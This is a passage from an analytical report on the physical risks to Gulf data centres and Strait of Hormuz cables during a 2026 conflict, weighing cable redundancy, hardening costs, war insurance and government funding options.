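In April, Iran described the cables in the Strait of Hormuz as a weak point in the region's digital economy, according to Dawn's *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026). By October, a deputy head of the Revolutionary Guard had said the Guard could target seven cables there if Iranian infrastructure was attacked, and two unnamed security officials had told Reuters that detailed plans existed. One added that Iran would try to prevent repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thought the threats were meant to make Gulf governments and American companies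 press Washington not to resume the war.

In early November the Financial Times reported that at least four ships linked to Iran had lingered above cables in the Gulf of Oman, just outside the strait. Windward, the Israeli company that tracked them, said their behaviour was consistent with mapping the cables or placing explosives (Ynet, *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says*, 2026). Three were tankers under US sanctions, and such ships often switch off their trackers to hide oil sales. Windward's better evidence is that the ships sailed normally until they reached the cable routes. No case of Iran cutting a Gulf cable in 2026 appeared to have been confirmed by then, so the proven damage to the region's digital infrastructure was still to data centres.

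Sources count the cables in the strait differently. The Guard gave a figure of seven, Ynet cites TeleGeography for six, and The National (2026) quotes the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, as counting five active segments. The exact number has little bearing on the risk. Mauldin explains that companies laid all the cables on the Omani side because of long-standing difficulties with Iran, so they are tightly clustered and form one shared-risk route.

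Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait, so losing it would be mainly a regional problem. TeleGeography's regional map and analysis show how the consequences would vary by country:

- **Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar** have coasts only inside the Gulf. All three have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has another to Iraq.
- **The UAE** lands most of its cables on its other coast, outside the strait, and also has land connections to its neighbours.
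- **Saudi Arabia** gets most of its international bandwidth through the Red Sea.

Ynet reports that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on the cables under the strait. Mauldin's account is more convincing for Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar because it names their land links. But he warns that those links may be too small to carry all the diverted traffic, as in the seven-cable example, and that fighting could damage them too.

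Repairs would be difficult. When Mauldin checked in March, the Emirati company that maintains the Gulf's cables had five ships, but only one was inside the Gulf. If the strait were closed, that ship would have to do all the repairs there. Insurance would also cost more, and permits might take longer.

### Routes across Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Any new sea cable from Bahrain, Kuwait or Qatar to the open ocean has to pass through Hormuz, so a second route has to cross land. One planned cable, SeaMeWe-6, was to come through the Gulf to Bahrain and continue overland through Saudi Arabia towards Europe, bypassing the Red Sea. It would give Bahrain a better connection westwards, but traffic from Asia would still have to pass through Hormuz. Mauldin reported in March that the project appeared to be delayed.

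Other proposed routes run north. Emirati and Iraqi investors have announced WorldLink, a $700 million cable from the UAE under the Gulf to Iraq and then overland to Turkey. It would avoid both straits, but its undersea section would still be within Iran's reach. The Saudi operator STC has agreed to build SilkLink, a fibre network across Syria that could carry Gulf traffic to the Mediterranean. From the Syrian coast, the data would need another submarine cable, which could also fail, as has happened in Syria before.

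People often cut land fibre, usually with a digger, but a crew can drive to the break and may repair it within hours. A land route also depends on the goodwill of every country it crosses, so a Gulf state would be best protected by land links through two different neighbours. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on sea and land connections in the Middle East by 2030, which suggests that at least the largest cloud companies can afford to help fund such routes.

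### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New sea route | Large capacity away from an existing danger area | Takes around two years or more, and war can stop the work |
| Land link | A path that avoids straits and needs no repair ship | Often smaller, and depends on neighbouring states |
| Several landing stations | Protection against the loss of one building or stretch of coast | Little help if the cables meet again offshore |
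| Reserved capacity | Room for diverted traffic on a surviving route | Costs money while it sits idle |
| Repair agreement | Access to a ship, crew and spare cable | The ship still needs permission and safe water |
| Satellite | A link that needs no cable to the coast | Tiny capacity compared with fibre |

New sea routes are the slowest remedy. The ITU estimates that a transoceanic cable takes around 30 months, including typically six to 12 months for permits. Fighting and permit problems in the Red Sea have delayed several systems, including 2Africa and Africa-1. A country that waits for a crisis before ordering a cable will therefore probably get it too late.

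After a cut, capacity reserved in advance is available much sooner, if its route does not share the same risks as the main one. The contract has to guarantee that capacity to the customer, because after a major cut every company in the region may try to buy the same spare capacity. A small data-centre operator cannot build a cable, but it can lease a small guaranteed overland connection and decide which services would use it.

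Under repair agreements, many cable owners share spare parts and the cost of ships. This works well for occasional faults, but if an attacker cuts six cables at once, the owners have to wait their turn. They should therefore agree on an order of repair beforehand. Governments can help by approving ships and crews in advance. In testimony to Congress, TeleGeography urged the US government to use diplomacy to reduce permit delays in foreign waters.

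### What satellites can carry

A satellite link avoids the local ducts, landing station and seabed, and it can take over within minutes. When the Red Sea cables failed in 2025, Yemen's main network lost two international carriers, and Madory found that it moved at least part of its traffic to a satellite provider.

Satellites carry far less data than cables. A modern submarine cable can carry more than 100 terabits a second, while one of SpaceX's V2 Mini Starlink satellites can send roughly 100 gigabits a second to the ground. Replacing the 12 terabits a second in the strait example would take the full output of 120 of these satellites, all over the same small country at once. SpaceX designed its next generation for about a terabit a second each, which would reduce the number to 12. But satellites serving the same area have to share a limited range of radio frequencies, and each one passes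 overhead in minutes while also serving other customers.

A small link is still useful if the operator reserves it for small messages. A one-gigabit-per-second link could carry about 60,000 two-kilobyte payment messages a second. It would also let engineers abroad log in, check the machines and redirect users to another region. But it would be far too slow for bulk copying, since 500 terabytes would take more than six weeks.

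## What protection costs and how far the military model fits

Every measure discussed so far, from a concrete roof to reserved cable capacity, costs money that an operator could spend on more computers. In Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything*, Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks recommends looking at the threats "as a military planner would". Military planners face a similar problem at air bases, where very expensive aircraft stand at fixed sites that an enemy can easily find, and they still disagree about how much to spend on concrete protection.

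### The dispute over aircraft shelters

Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, traces the idea to the Vietnam War. After mortars and rockets destroyed parked aircraft in Vietnam, the US Air Force built 373 hardened shelters between 1968 and 1970 and found them effective. The United States and its allies had built about 1,000 by the end of the Cold War.

China has since built far more. Walton and Shugart, in *Concrete Sky* (2025), count over 3,000 Chinese aircraft shelters, hardened and unhardened, enough to house and hide most of the country's combat aircraft. Since the early 2010s the United States has added only two hardened shelters within 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 km) of the Taiwan Strait, outside South Korea. Walton and Shugart especially criticise the Pentagon's plan not to build shelters costing about $30 million each for new B-21 bombers that cost over $600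 million each.

At those prices, a shelter costs at most 5% as much as the bomber inside. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the bomber by five percentage points over the shelter's lifetime. The threshold may be lower, because an air force cannot quickly replace a bomber during a war.

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, disagrees. In Breaking Defense's *USAF Chief Wilsbach on hardened shelters, T-7 flight and F-35 delays* (2026), he argued that either side can destroy any shelter less than 100 feet (30 metres) underground, so the money is better spent on stopping the weapons. Building shelters as well as stopping the weapons would cost even more, and a shelter cannot move. He made an exception for nets, which are cheap and can keep a small drone away from a $2 billion aircraft. Other Air Force generals prefer to spread aircraft over distant airfields,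 according to TWZ's *USAF Generals Downplay Calls For More Hardened Aircraft Shelters In Pacific Theater*.

Both sides want more air defence and more dispersal, and few people think the bases are safe as they are. *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense*, a RAND study by Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues (2025), found that air base defence had not kept pace with the threats. The two sides disagree over whether to build shelters that one accurate missile can destroy. Walton and Shugart judge an air base by how many weapons an enemy would need to disable it. A single warhead that scatters small bombs can wreck a row of aircraft in the open, but shelters force the attacker to aim a separate weapon at each one, including the empty ones. Wilsbach's objection is strongest when the enemy has plenty of accurate missiles.

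The case for sheltering a data centre likewise depends on which weapons the operator expects. Ukraine's concrete shelters protected transformers from many drones but failed in at least one case against a heavy rocket. The argument for shelters therefore applies fairly well if the operator mainly expects drones. Wilsbach's argument is stronger if the threat is cruise missiles, which Iran says it fired at Amazon in Bahrain.

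Dispersal is harder for data centres to copy. An aircraft can fly to another airfield when a warning comes. A data centre's operator can transfer software and data but not the machines, so it has to buy a second set in advance for another site.

### Military and commercial planning compared

| Decision | Air force | Commercial operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the design-basis threat | Intelligence, security and engineering staff | The company, usually without secret intelligence |
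| What loss is acceptable | Some aircraft and buildings, if enough missions continue | Minutes or hours of downtime, and little or no customer data |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through the defence budget | Shareholders at first, then customers through higher prices |
| What counts as success | The base keeps operating, or the enemy runs short of weapons | Services continue, and protection costs less than the losses it prevents |

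A company can partly make up for its lack of military intelligence by using published reports, which give the size of a Shahed's warhead and the number of drones that reached particular sites. An engineer could use these figures to write a reasonable first specification, such as three 90 kg warheads hitting one roof in a night, and ask the government whether it is too low. The company would still need the government to tell it which buildings an enemy has been studying.

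The military practice of planning to lose part of a force is harder to apply to data centres, and it suits processors better than data. An air base that loses 10 of its 50 aircraft can still fly about 80% of its missions. Similarly, an operator that loses a fifth of its servers can drop its least urgent work and keep running the rest. But if a bank loses the only copy of 20% of its accounts, the surviving records don't help those customers.

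Armed forces and companies both have limited budgets. Walton and Shugart want the US Army to fund more air defence with money from its manoeuvre forces, the units that fight on the ground. But many businesses can avoid the danger more cheaply than any air force can. A cloud company can build its next site in Spain or India, whereas an air force that has to operate in the western Pacific needs bases there.

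Forcing an enemy to use more weapons is also worth less to a company than to an air force. If a shelter makes the enemy fire ten missiles instead of one, an air force gains even if the tenth destroys the aircraft, because those missiles cannot hit anything else. A data centre's owner has still lost the building. Only the government defending the whole country benefits when the enemy uses up missiles, which is one reason to ask it to share the cost of protection.

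### When $3 billion of protection pays for itself

Todd Stein, an investor, argues that owners should compare sites by their risk-adjusted cost, which includes the likely cost of attacks as well as building and running the site. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, expects large, concentrated sites to look less cheap on this measure, and several smaller ones to look better. He gives no worked figures, but the calculation is simple. These assumptions are illustrative:

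| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the campus, including chips | $30 billion |
| Extra protection, paid at the start | $3 billion |
| Loss from one serious attack, including repairs, new equipment and lost business | $15 billion |
| Share of that loss the protection prevents | 100% |
| Life of the campus | 15 years |

The protection breaks even when its cost equals the losses it can be expected to prevent:

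p = C / (L × T × e)

Here p is the yearly chance of a serious attack, C is the cost of protection, L is the loss, T is the number of years and e is the share of the loss prevented. With the values above, the break-even value of p is 3 / (15 × 15 × 1), or about 1.3%, so protection is worth buying if the owner expects such an attack more often than about once in 75 years. This calculation leaves out discounting, which counts future money as worth less than money today. With a discount rate of 8% a year, the break-even chance rises to about 2.3%.

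No real protection prevents every loss. This table gives the owner's expected gain or loss over 15 years, without discounting, for different odds and levels of effectiveness:

| Yearly chance of attack | Prevents all the loss | Prevents half | Prevents a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$1.9 billion | −$2.4 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| 1% | −$0.8 billion | −$1.9 billion | −$2.4 billion |
| 2% | +$1.5 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$1.9 billion |
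| 5% | +$8.3 billion | +$2.6 billion | −$0.2 billion |

If the protection prevents only a quarter of the loss, it costs slightly more than it saves, even with a 5% yearly chance of attack. Owners therefore need test results showing how well the protection works, as well as a forecast of how likely an attack is.

Chips lose value as they age, which lowers the average loss from an attack and raises the break-even chance. Law firm Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026) describes projects worth about $30 billion without processors and up to $60 billion with them, so chips can plausibly make up half the cost. If they are also half of the $15 billion loss and the owner replaces them every five years, an attack would on average destroy them halfway through their life, when they are worth perhaps half what they cost. The average loss then falls to about $11.3 billion, and the break-even chance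 rises to 1.8%. If chips are three-quarters of the cost, it rises to 2.1%.

However, the price of walls and roofs depends on the size of the building rather than the value of its contents. If half of the $30 billion is chips, and protection costs 10% of the building's cost, excluding the chips, the bill is $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion. The break-even chance is then about 0.9%. A campus full of expensive chips can therefore be a better candidate for hardening than an ordinary one, provided the chips would survive behind the walls.

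Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls or protection for servers add about 5–7% to the cost of a data centre, or $1.5–2.1 billion on a $30 billion campus. If these features prevented only a quarter of the loss, which is possible for walls that a drone can fly over, the break-even chance would be 2.7–3.7%. They would then be worse value than the $3 billion package in the example, despite being cheaper.

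The calculation compares protection only with doing nothing. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. If copies and standby capacity elsewhere cut the loss from $15 billion to $10 billion, the break-even chance for the $3 billion of concrete rises from 1.3% to 2%. It makes sense to buy the cheapest measures first, and the expensive ones only if the remaining risk justifies them.

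The odds of an attack are the hardest part to estimate. According to the research firm DC Byte, cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres by mid-March. If "a handful" means five, about 2% were affected within three weeks. But that rate comes from open war, and most of those sites probably lost far less than half the value of a campus. A huge campus with American partners, though, may be a more tempting target than the average data centre.

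### War exclusions and political violence insurance

Insurance prices are another rough guide to the odds of an attack, because insurers lose money if they underestimate them. Ordinary property policies are not much help here, because most commercial ones contain a war exclusion, which removes cover for war damage, warns Bracewell (2026), a law firm that advises energy companies. Marsh (2026), an insurance broker, explains that insurers cannot reliably price war from past losses, and that one conflict could bankrupt them by damaging many properties at once. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, exclude war for the same reason.

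Owners who want this cover have to buy it separately. S&P Global identifies political violence and war-on-land policies as the types that pay for property damaged in attacks. Political violence insurance can cover risks ranging from riots and terrorism to war, depending on the wording. A policy that covers only terrorism may not pay for damage from a missile fired by a national army.

Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, obtained prices and limits from Joe Peiser of the broker Aon:

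| Gulf war and terrorism cover | Before the war | Early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of a $100 million policy | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Most cover available for one data centre | $3 billion | About $100 million |

The yearly price thus rose from 0.25% of the insured amount to 5%. S&P Global Ratings put it slightly higher for Gulf real estate, at 6–8% of the property's value, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). Both figures come from a period of heavy fighting, so they are a poor guide to a 15-year average. If a campus paid the wartime price of 5% one year in five and the pre-war 0.25% in the others, the average would be 1.2%, just below the break-even chance in the example. If it paid the wartime price every other year, the average would be 2.6%.

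Even these averages probably overstate the chance of a $15 billion loss, because the premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit, and a $100 million policy can pay out in full after a fairly small fire. On this evidence, the arguments for and against the $3 billion package are closely balanced for a Gulf campus, but the package is hard to justify in a country where war is unlikely.

For a large owner, the policy limit matters more than the price. A $100 million policy would cover about 0.3% of a $30 billion campus, or less than 1% of the loss in the example. At a premium rate of 5%, insuring the full $15 billion would cost $750 million a year, if an insurer would sell that much cover. Four years of premiums would then equal the cost of the protection.

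Large campuses are hard to insure even against ordinary accidents. Clyde & Co report that developers want policies that pay up to $10 billion for projects worth about $30 billion, but construction insurers usually cover no more than $4–4.5 billion. In November, Rosanes (2026) estimated in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of a very large campus is uninsured.

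Insurers also worry about how many policies one war could affect. Peiser estimated that they had $50 billion of war and political violence policies active in the Middle East, sold at the old prices. Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* puts the insured losses at up to $3 billion and reports tighter terms and smaller limits. Rosanes's *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (2026) summarises a report by the broker Howden on a similar problem with American storms. Around 80% of the data-centre floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail over ten years was in just 20 places. An insurer looking at one policy at a time would not notice this concentration, and could likewise treat three data centres in one city as separate risks when one war could hit all three.

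Browne Jacobson, also a law firm, expects disputes over where war ends and terrorism begins. In 2023 an American appeals court held that a war exclusion did not apply to a state-sponsored cyberattack on the drug company Merck. A drone strike by a national air force is much more clearly an act of war, but some of the damage at data centres is less direct, and insurers and owners could argue over debris from an interceptor or water from fire hoses after a strike. An owner can reduce the risk of a dispute by having the same insurer write the property and war policies, or at least by checking that there is no gap in cover between them.

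Many loans and leases require war insurance at all times, so an owner whose insurer cancels may be in breach of contract even before any attack, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). Lenders could use the same clauses to demand hardening or off-site backups in return for accepting a lower insurance limit.

Insurers could in principle pay for some protection through discounts, but only a little at present coverage limits. Halving the premium on a $100 million policy would save $2.5 million a year, or less than $40 million over 15 years. That might pay for nets and shelters around a few transformers, but it is about 1% of the $3 billion package.

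### What investors and cloud companies have done

Building in the Gulf has continued since the strikes, most visibly in Saudi Arabia. On 1 September 2026, the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) said in *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) that Amazon's first cloud region in the country was on track to open in December. Planned investment in the cloud region exceeds $5.3 billion. Amazon and Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, will also provide up to 50 MW of AI capacity by 2028.

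Amazon had announced the region in March 2024, two years before the first strike, so the opening shows only that the company did not abandon a project it had largely paid for. The 50 MW agreement is more recent and is better evidence of confidence, though it is much smaller than the UAE campus.

Fattah and colleagues report that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and plans more than 6 GW of computing. Humain and the developer DataVolt are building 100 MW on the Red Sea coast, part of a 360 MW first phase, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). The site is more than 1,000 km from Iran, compared with a little over 200 km for Bahrain. The distance gives defenders more warning, but Iran's longer-range drones and missiles can probably still reach the site.

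Microsoft intends to spend over $10 billion in four Gulf states by 2030, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). It had also promised to open its Saudi cloud region in November. The region was still listed as coming soon on 28 November, according to آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026). A delay of a few weeks is common in large projects and does not by itself suggest that the war has made Microsoft reconsider its plans.

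Soliman concludes that Iran tried and failed to make investors nervous about the Gulf. He counts 8–10 GW of planned AI computing in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. His conclusion is probably right about governments and local funds. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data-centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but foreign ones were split, with some preferring to wait.

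Outside analysts disagree about how much money will go elsewhere. Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley told Tom's Hardware that hyperscalers could divert projects to South-East Asia, Japan and Australia, while Whyte saw no slowdown in the Gulf. Whyte's firm sells advice to companies working in dangerous places, so demand for its services is an imperfect guide to how much is being built. Both forecasts could be right if large state-backed projects continue and smaller ones that depend on loans or foreign customers do not.

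A finished data centre also needs customers. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University and an AI investor, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Khazna, which is building the UAE campus, said it had seen no slowdown in demand. Both views are hard to check until the new capacity opens and companies report how much of it customers use.

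Part of the response to the attacks has been dispersal. A private equity manager told Semafor in March that interest in European data centres was stronger than expected. Semafor also reported that Amazon's share price had risen since the attacks and that analysts expected customers to buy more storage in more places. If the analysts are right, a cloud company can earn more after a strike, because its customers pay for the extra copies. That gives it less reason to spend its own money on hardening, unless customers start choosing providers by how well they protect their buildings.

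### Operators and customers

The operator pays for protection first, and customers eventually pay much of the cost. Antoniuk quotes Nikita Tsaplin, head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS, who expects tougher protection to raise capital spending significantly and, in the long run, the price of computing.

The rise need not be large. Spread evenly over 15 years, $3 billion is $200 million a year before interest. If the campus draws 1 GW, that is about 2.3 US cents for every kilowatt-hour it could use, less than many businesses pay for electricity. Customers who need the protection might accept this, but a company training an AI model may prefer to save the money and store its checkpoints at another site. An operator could serve both groups by hardening one building and charging more for it.

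Competition makes protecting a whole campus difficult. If one operator adds 10% to its costs and its rival adds nothing, the rival wins the customers who only compare prices, though an attack could change that. A common minimum standard removes that disadvantage. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that he expects governments to introduce minimum security standards and audits for data centres as they come to regard them as critical infrastructure.

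### Russia's decree

Russia has gone further with Decree No. 604 of 24 August 2026, which allows the state to take temporary control of poorly protected infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026) reports that the decree applies to both Russian and foreign owners and that the state uses a procedure created in 2023 for taking over the assets of investors from "unfriendly" countries. Associated Press' *Putin decree lets Russia take control of infrastructure* (2026) adds that owners can also lose control if they fail to rebuild after a strike.

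The decree names communications facilities, and The Insider notes that its list is open-ended, so the government could probably apply it to almost any large data centre. Meduza's *Here’s what we know about Putin’s decree empowering the Russian state* (2026) also describes the decree's main provisions as open to very broad interpretation.

A threat of this kind gives owners a strong reason to act quickly, but without a clear definition of adequate protection, they may spend on whatever inspectors can easily see. Owners who think the state might take their building also have less reason to invest in it for the long term. A published design-basis threat would reduce both problems.

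The decree also doesn't say who should pay. Before it came out, Russian companies had asked the government for clear rules on financing drone protection, according to Nasha Niva. The authorities had allowed some of them to acquire radar, jamming equipment and anti-aircraft systems, but at their own expense. The strikes on Yandex came about six weeks after the decree, too soon for anyone to have built much, so they are not a fair test of whether the decree works.

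### The UAE, the EU, Britain and the United States

None of these governments has an equivalent of the Russian decree for data centres, and their approaches to paying for protection differ.

In the UAE, public and private money are already hard to separate. The armed forces defend the airspace, and the state investment company Mubadala owns part of G42, which is building the AI campus. If the revised design costs more, the state will bear some of the extra cost whichever budget it comes from. The government does not appear to have published a blast or drone standard that other owners must meet. The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones cites, argues that Gulf states should protect data centres with the same air defences as refineries and desalination plants. Each owner would not have to buy its own, but the same interceptors would have to cover more sites.

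The European Union relies on general duties. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires larger data-centre and cloud companies to manage risks to their systems and the systems' physical surroundings, with measures proportionate to the danger and the cost. National regulators can impose heavy fines. A companion directive on critical infrastructure exempts digital companies from most of its obligations, but lets member states give critical operators money where the public interest justifies it. Neither directive specifies a drone or warhead to design against, so a regulator in Estonia could reasonably demand stricter protection than a regulator in Portugal.

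Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives their owners closer contact with the government's security advisers and priority help in an emergency, but no construction funding. *Terrorism Threats to Data Centres* (2026), published by Pool Re, a government-backed reinsurer that takes on terrorism risk from ordinary insurers, lists extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist and single-issue attackers as the most likely to target a British data centre. That helps an owner plan for arson or a small bomb, but not for a missile attack by a foreign state.

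The US government mostly offers private owners advice and leaves the spending to them. Since 2002 it has shared very large insured losses from terrorism, but for property the scheme excludes acts of war if Congress has declared the war. The government has been quicker to help shipping. According to Browne Jacobson, in April 2026 its development finance agency and the insurer Chubb announced up to $40 billion of cover for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz. A similar scheme could restore insurance for data centres, though a government would take on more risk with a building than with a ship, which can wait outside the strait until the fighting stops.

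NATO governments may be able to fund data centre protection through their June 2025 agreement to raise defence-related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go to items such as protecting critical infrastructure and civil preparedness. Data centres could qualify, but so could bridges, ports and power grids, and a ministry may find it easier to justify a grant to a public railway than to a private company such as Microsoft.

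### The case for public money and the objection to it

An outage also harms people who have no contract with the data centre. When Yandex's sites failed, diabetics lost a monitoring service and courts postponed hearings, but Yandex had no reason to budget for all of that harm. Suppose the $15 billion loss in the example would come with another $10 billion of harm to other people, and the yearly chance of attack is 1%. Over 15 years, the protection would save the owner an expected $2.25 billion, so the owner would not spend $3 billion on it. Including the harm to other people, the expected saving would be $3.75 billion. A public grant of a little over $750 million would persuade the owner to build the protection, and the public would avoid $1.5 billion of expected harm.

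The state is also arguably responsible for defending data centres, because citizens pay taxes partly for protection from foreign armies and most governments forbid companies to shoot down drones themselves. A state that reserves that power for itself would find it hard to blame an owner for being defenceless.

The main objection to public funding is that it can encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Suppose an exposed site costs $2 billion less than a safe one, but its yearly chance of a $15 billion loss is one percentage point higher. Over 15 years the extra risk adds $2.25 billion in expected losses, so a company that bears its own losses would choose the safe site. If the government promises to cover half the losses, the company's share falls to about $1.1 billion, and the exposed site becomes cheaper for the company. Critics of subsidised flood insurance in the United States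 make the same complaint about houses on flood plains.

The objection is weaker for buildings that already exist, since a grant cannot change where the owner put them, although the expectation of further grants can affect where owners build next. The objection is also weaker for a government like the UAE's, which wants computing on its own territory and so has to build near Iran. Such a government subsidises a risky location deliberately, and its own citizens bear most of the cost and get much of the benefit. American taxpayers would have more reason to object if the US government insured American companies' campuses in the Gulf, because those companies could have built somewhere safer.

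A government can limit the problem by requiring the owner to pay a fixed share of the cost and of any later loss, and by giving less to new sites in exposed places than to old ones. It could also pay only for the parts of a data centre that run essential services, such as the building that holds hospital records, and require a tested copy at another site before paying for any physical hardening. Hyperscalers can finance most hardening themselves, so grants would do more for smaller providers, such as the Ukrainian companies that Russia hit in September, whose customers may have no alternative.
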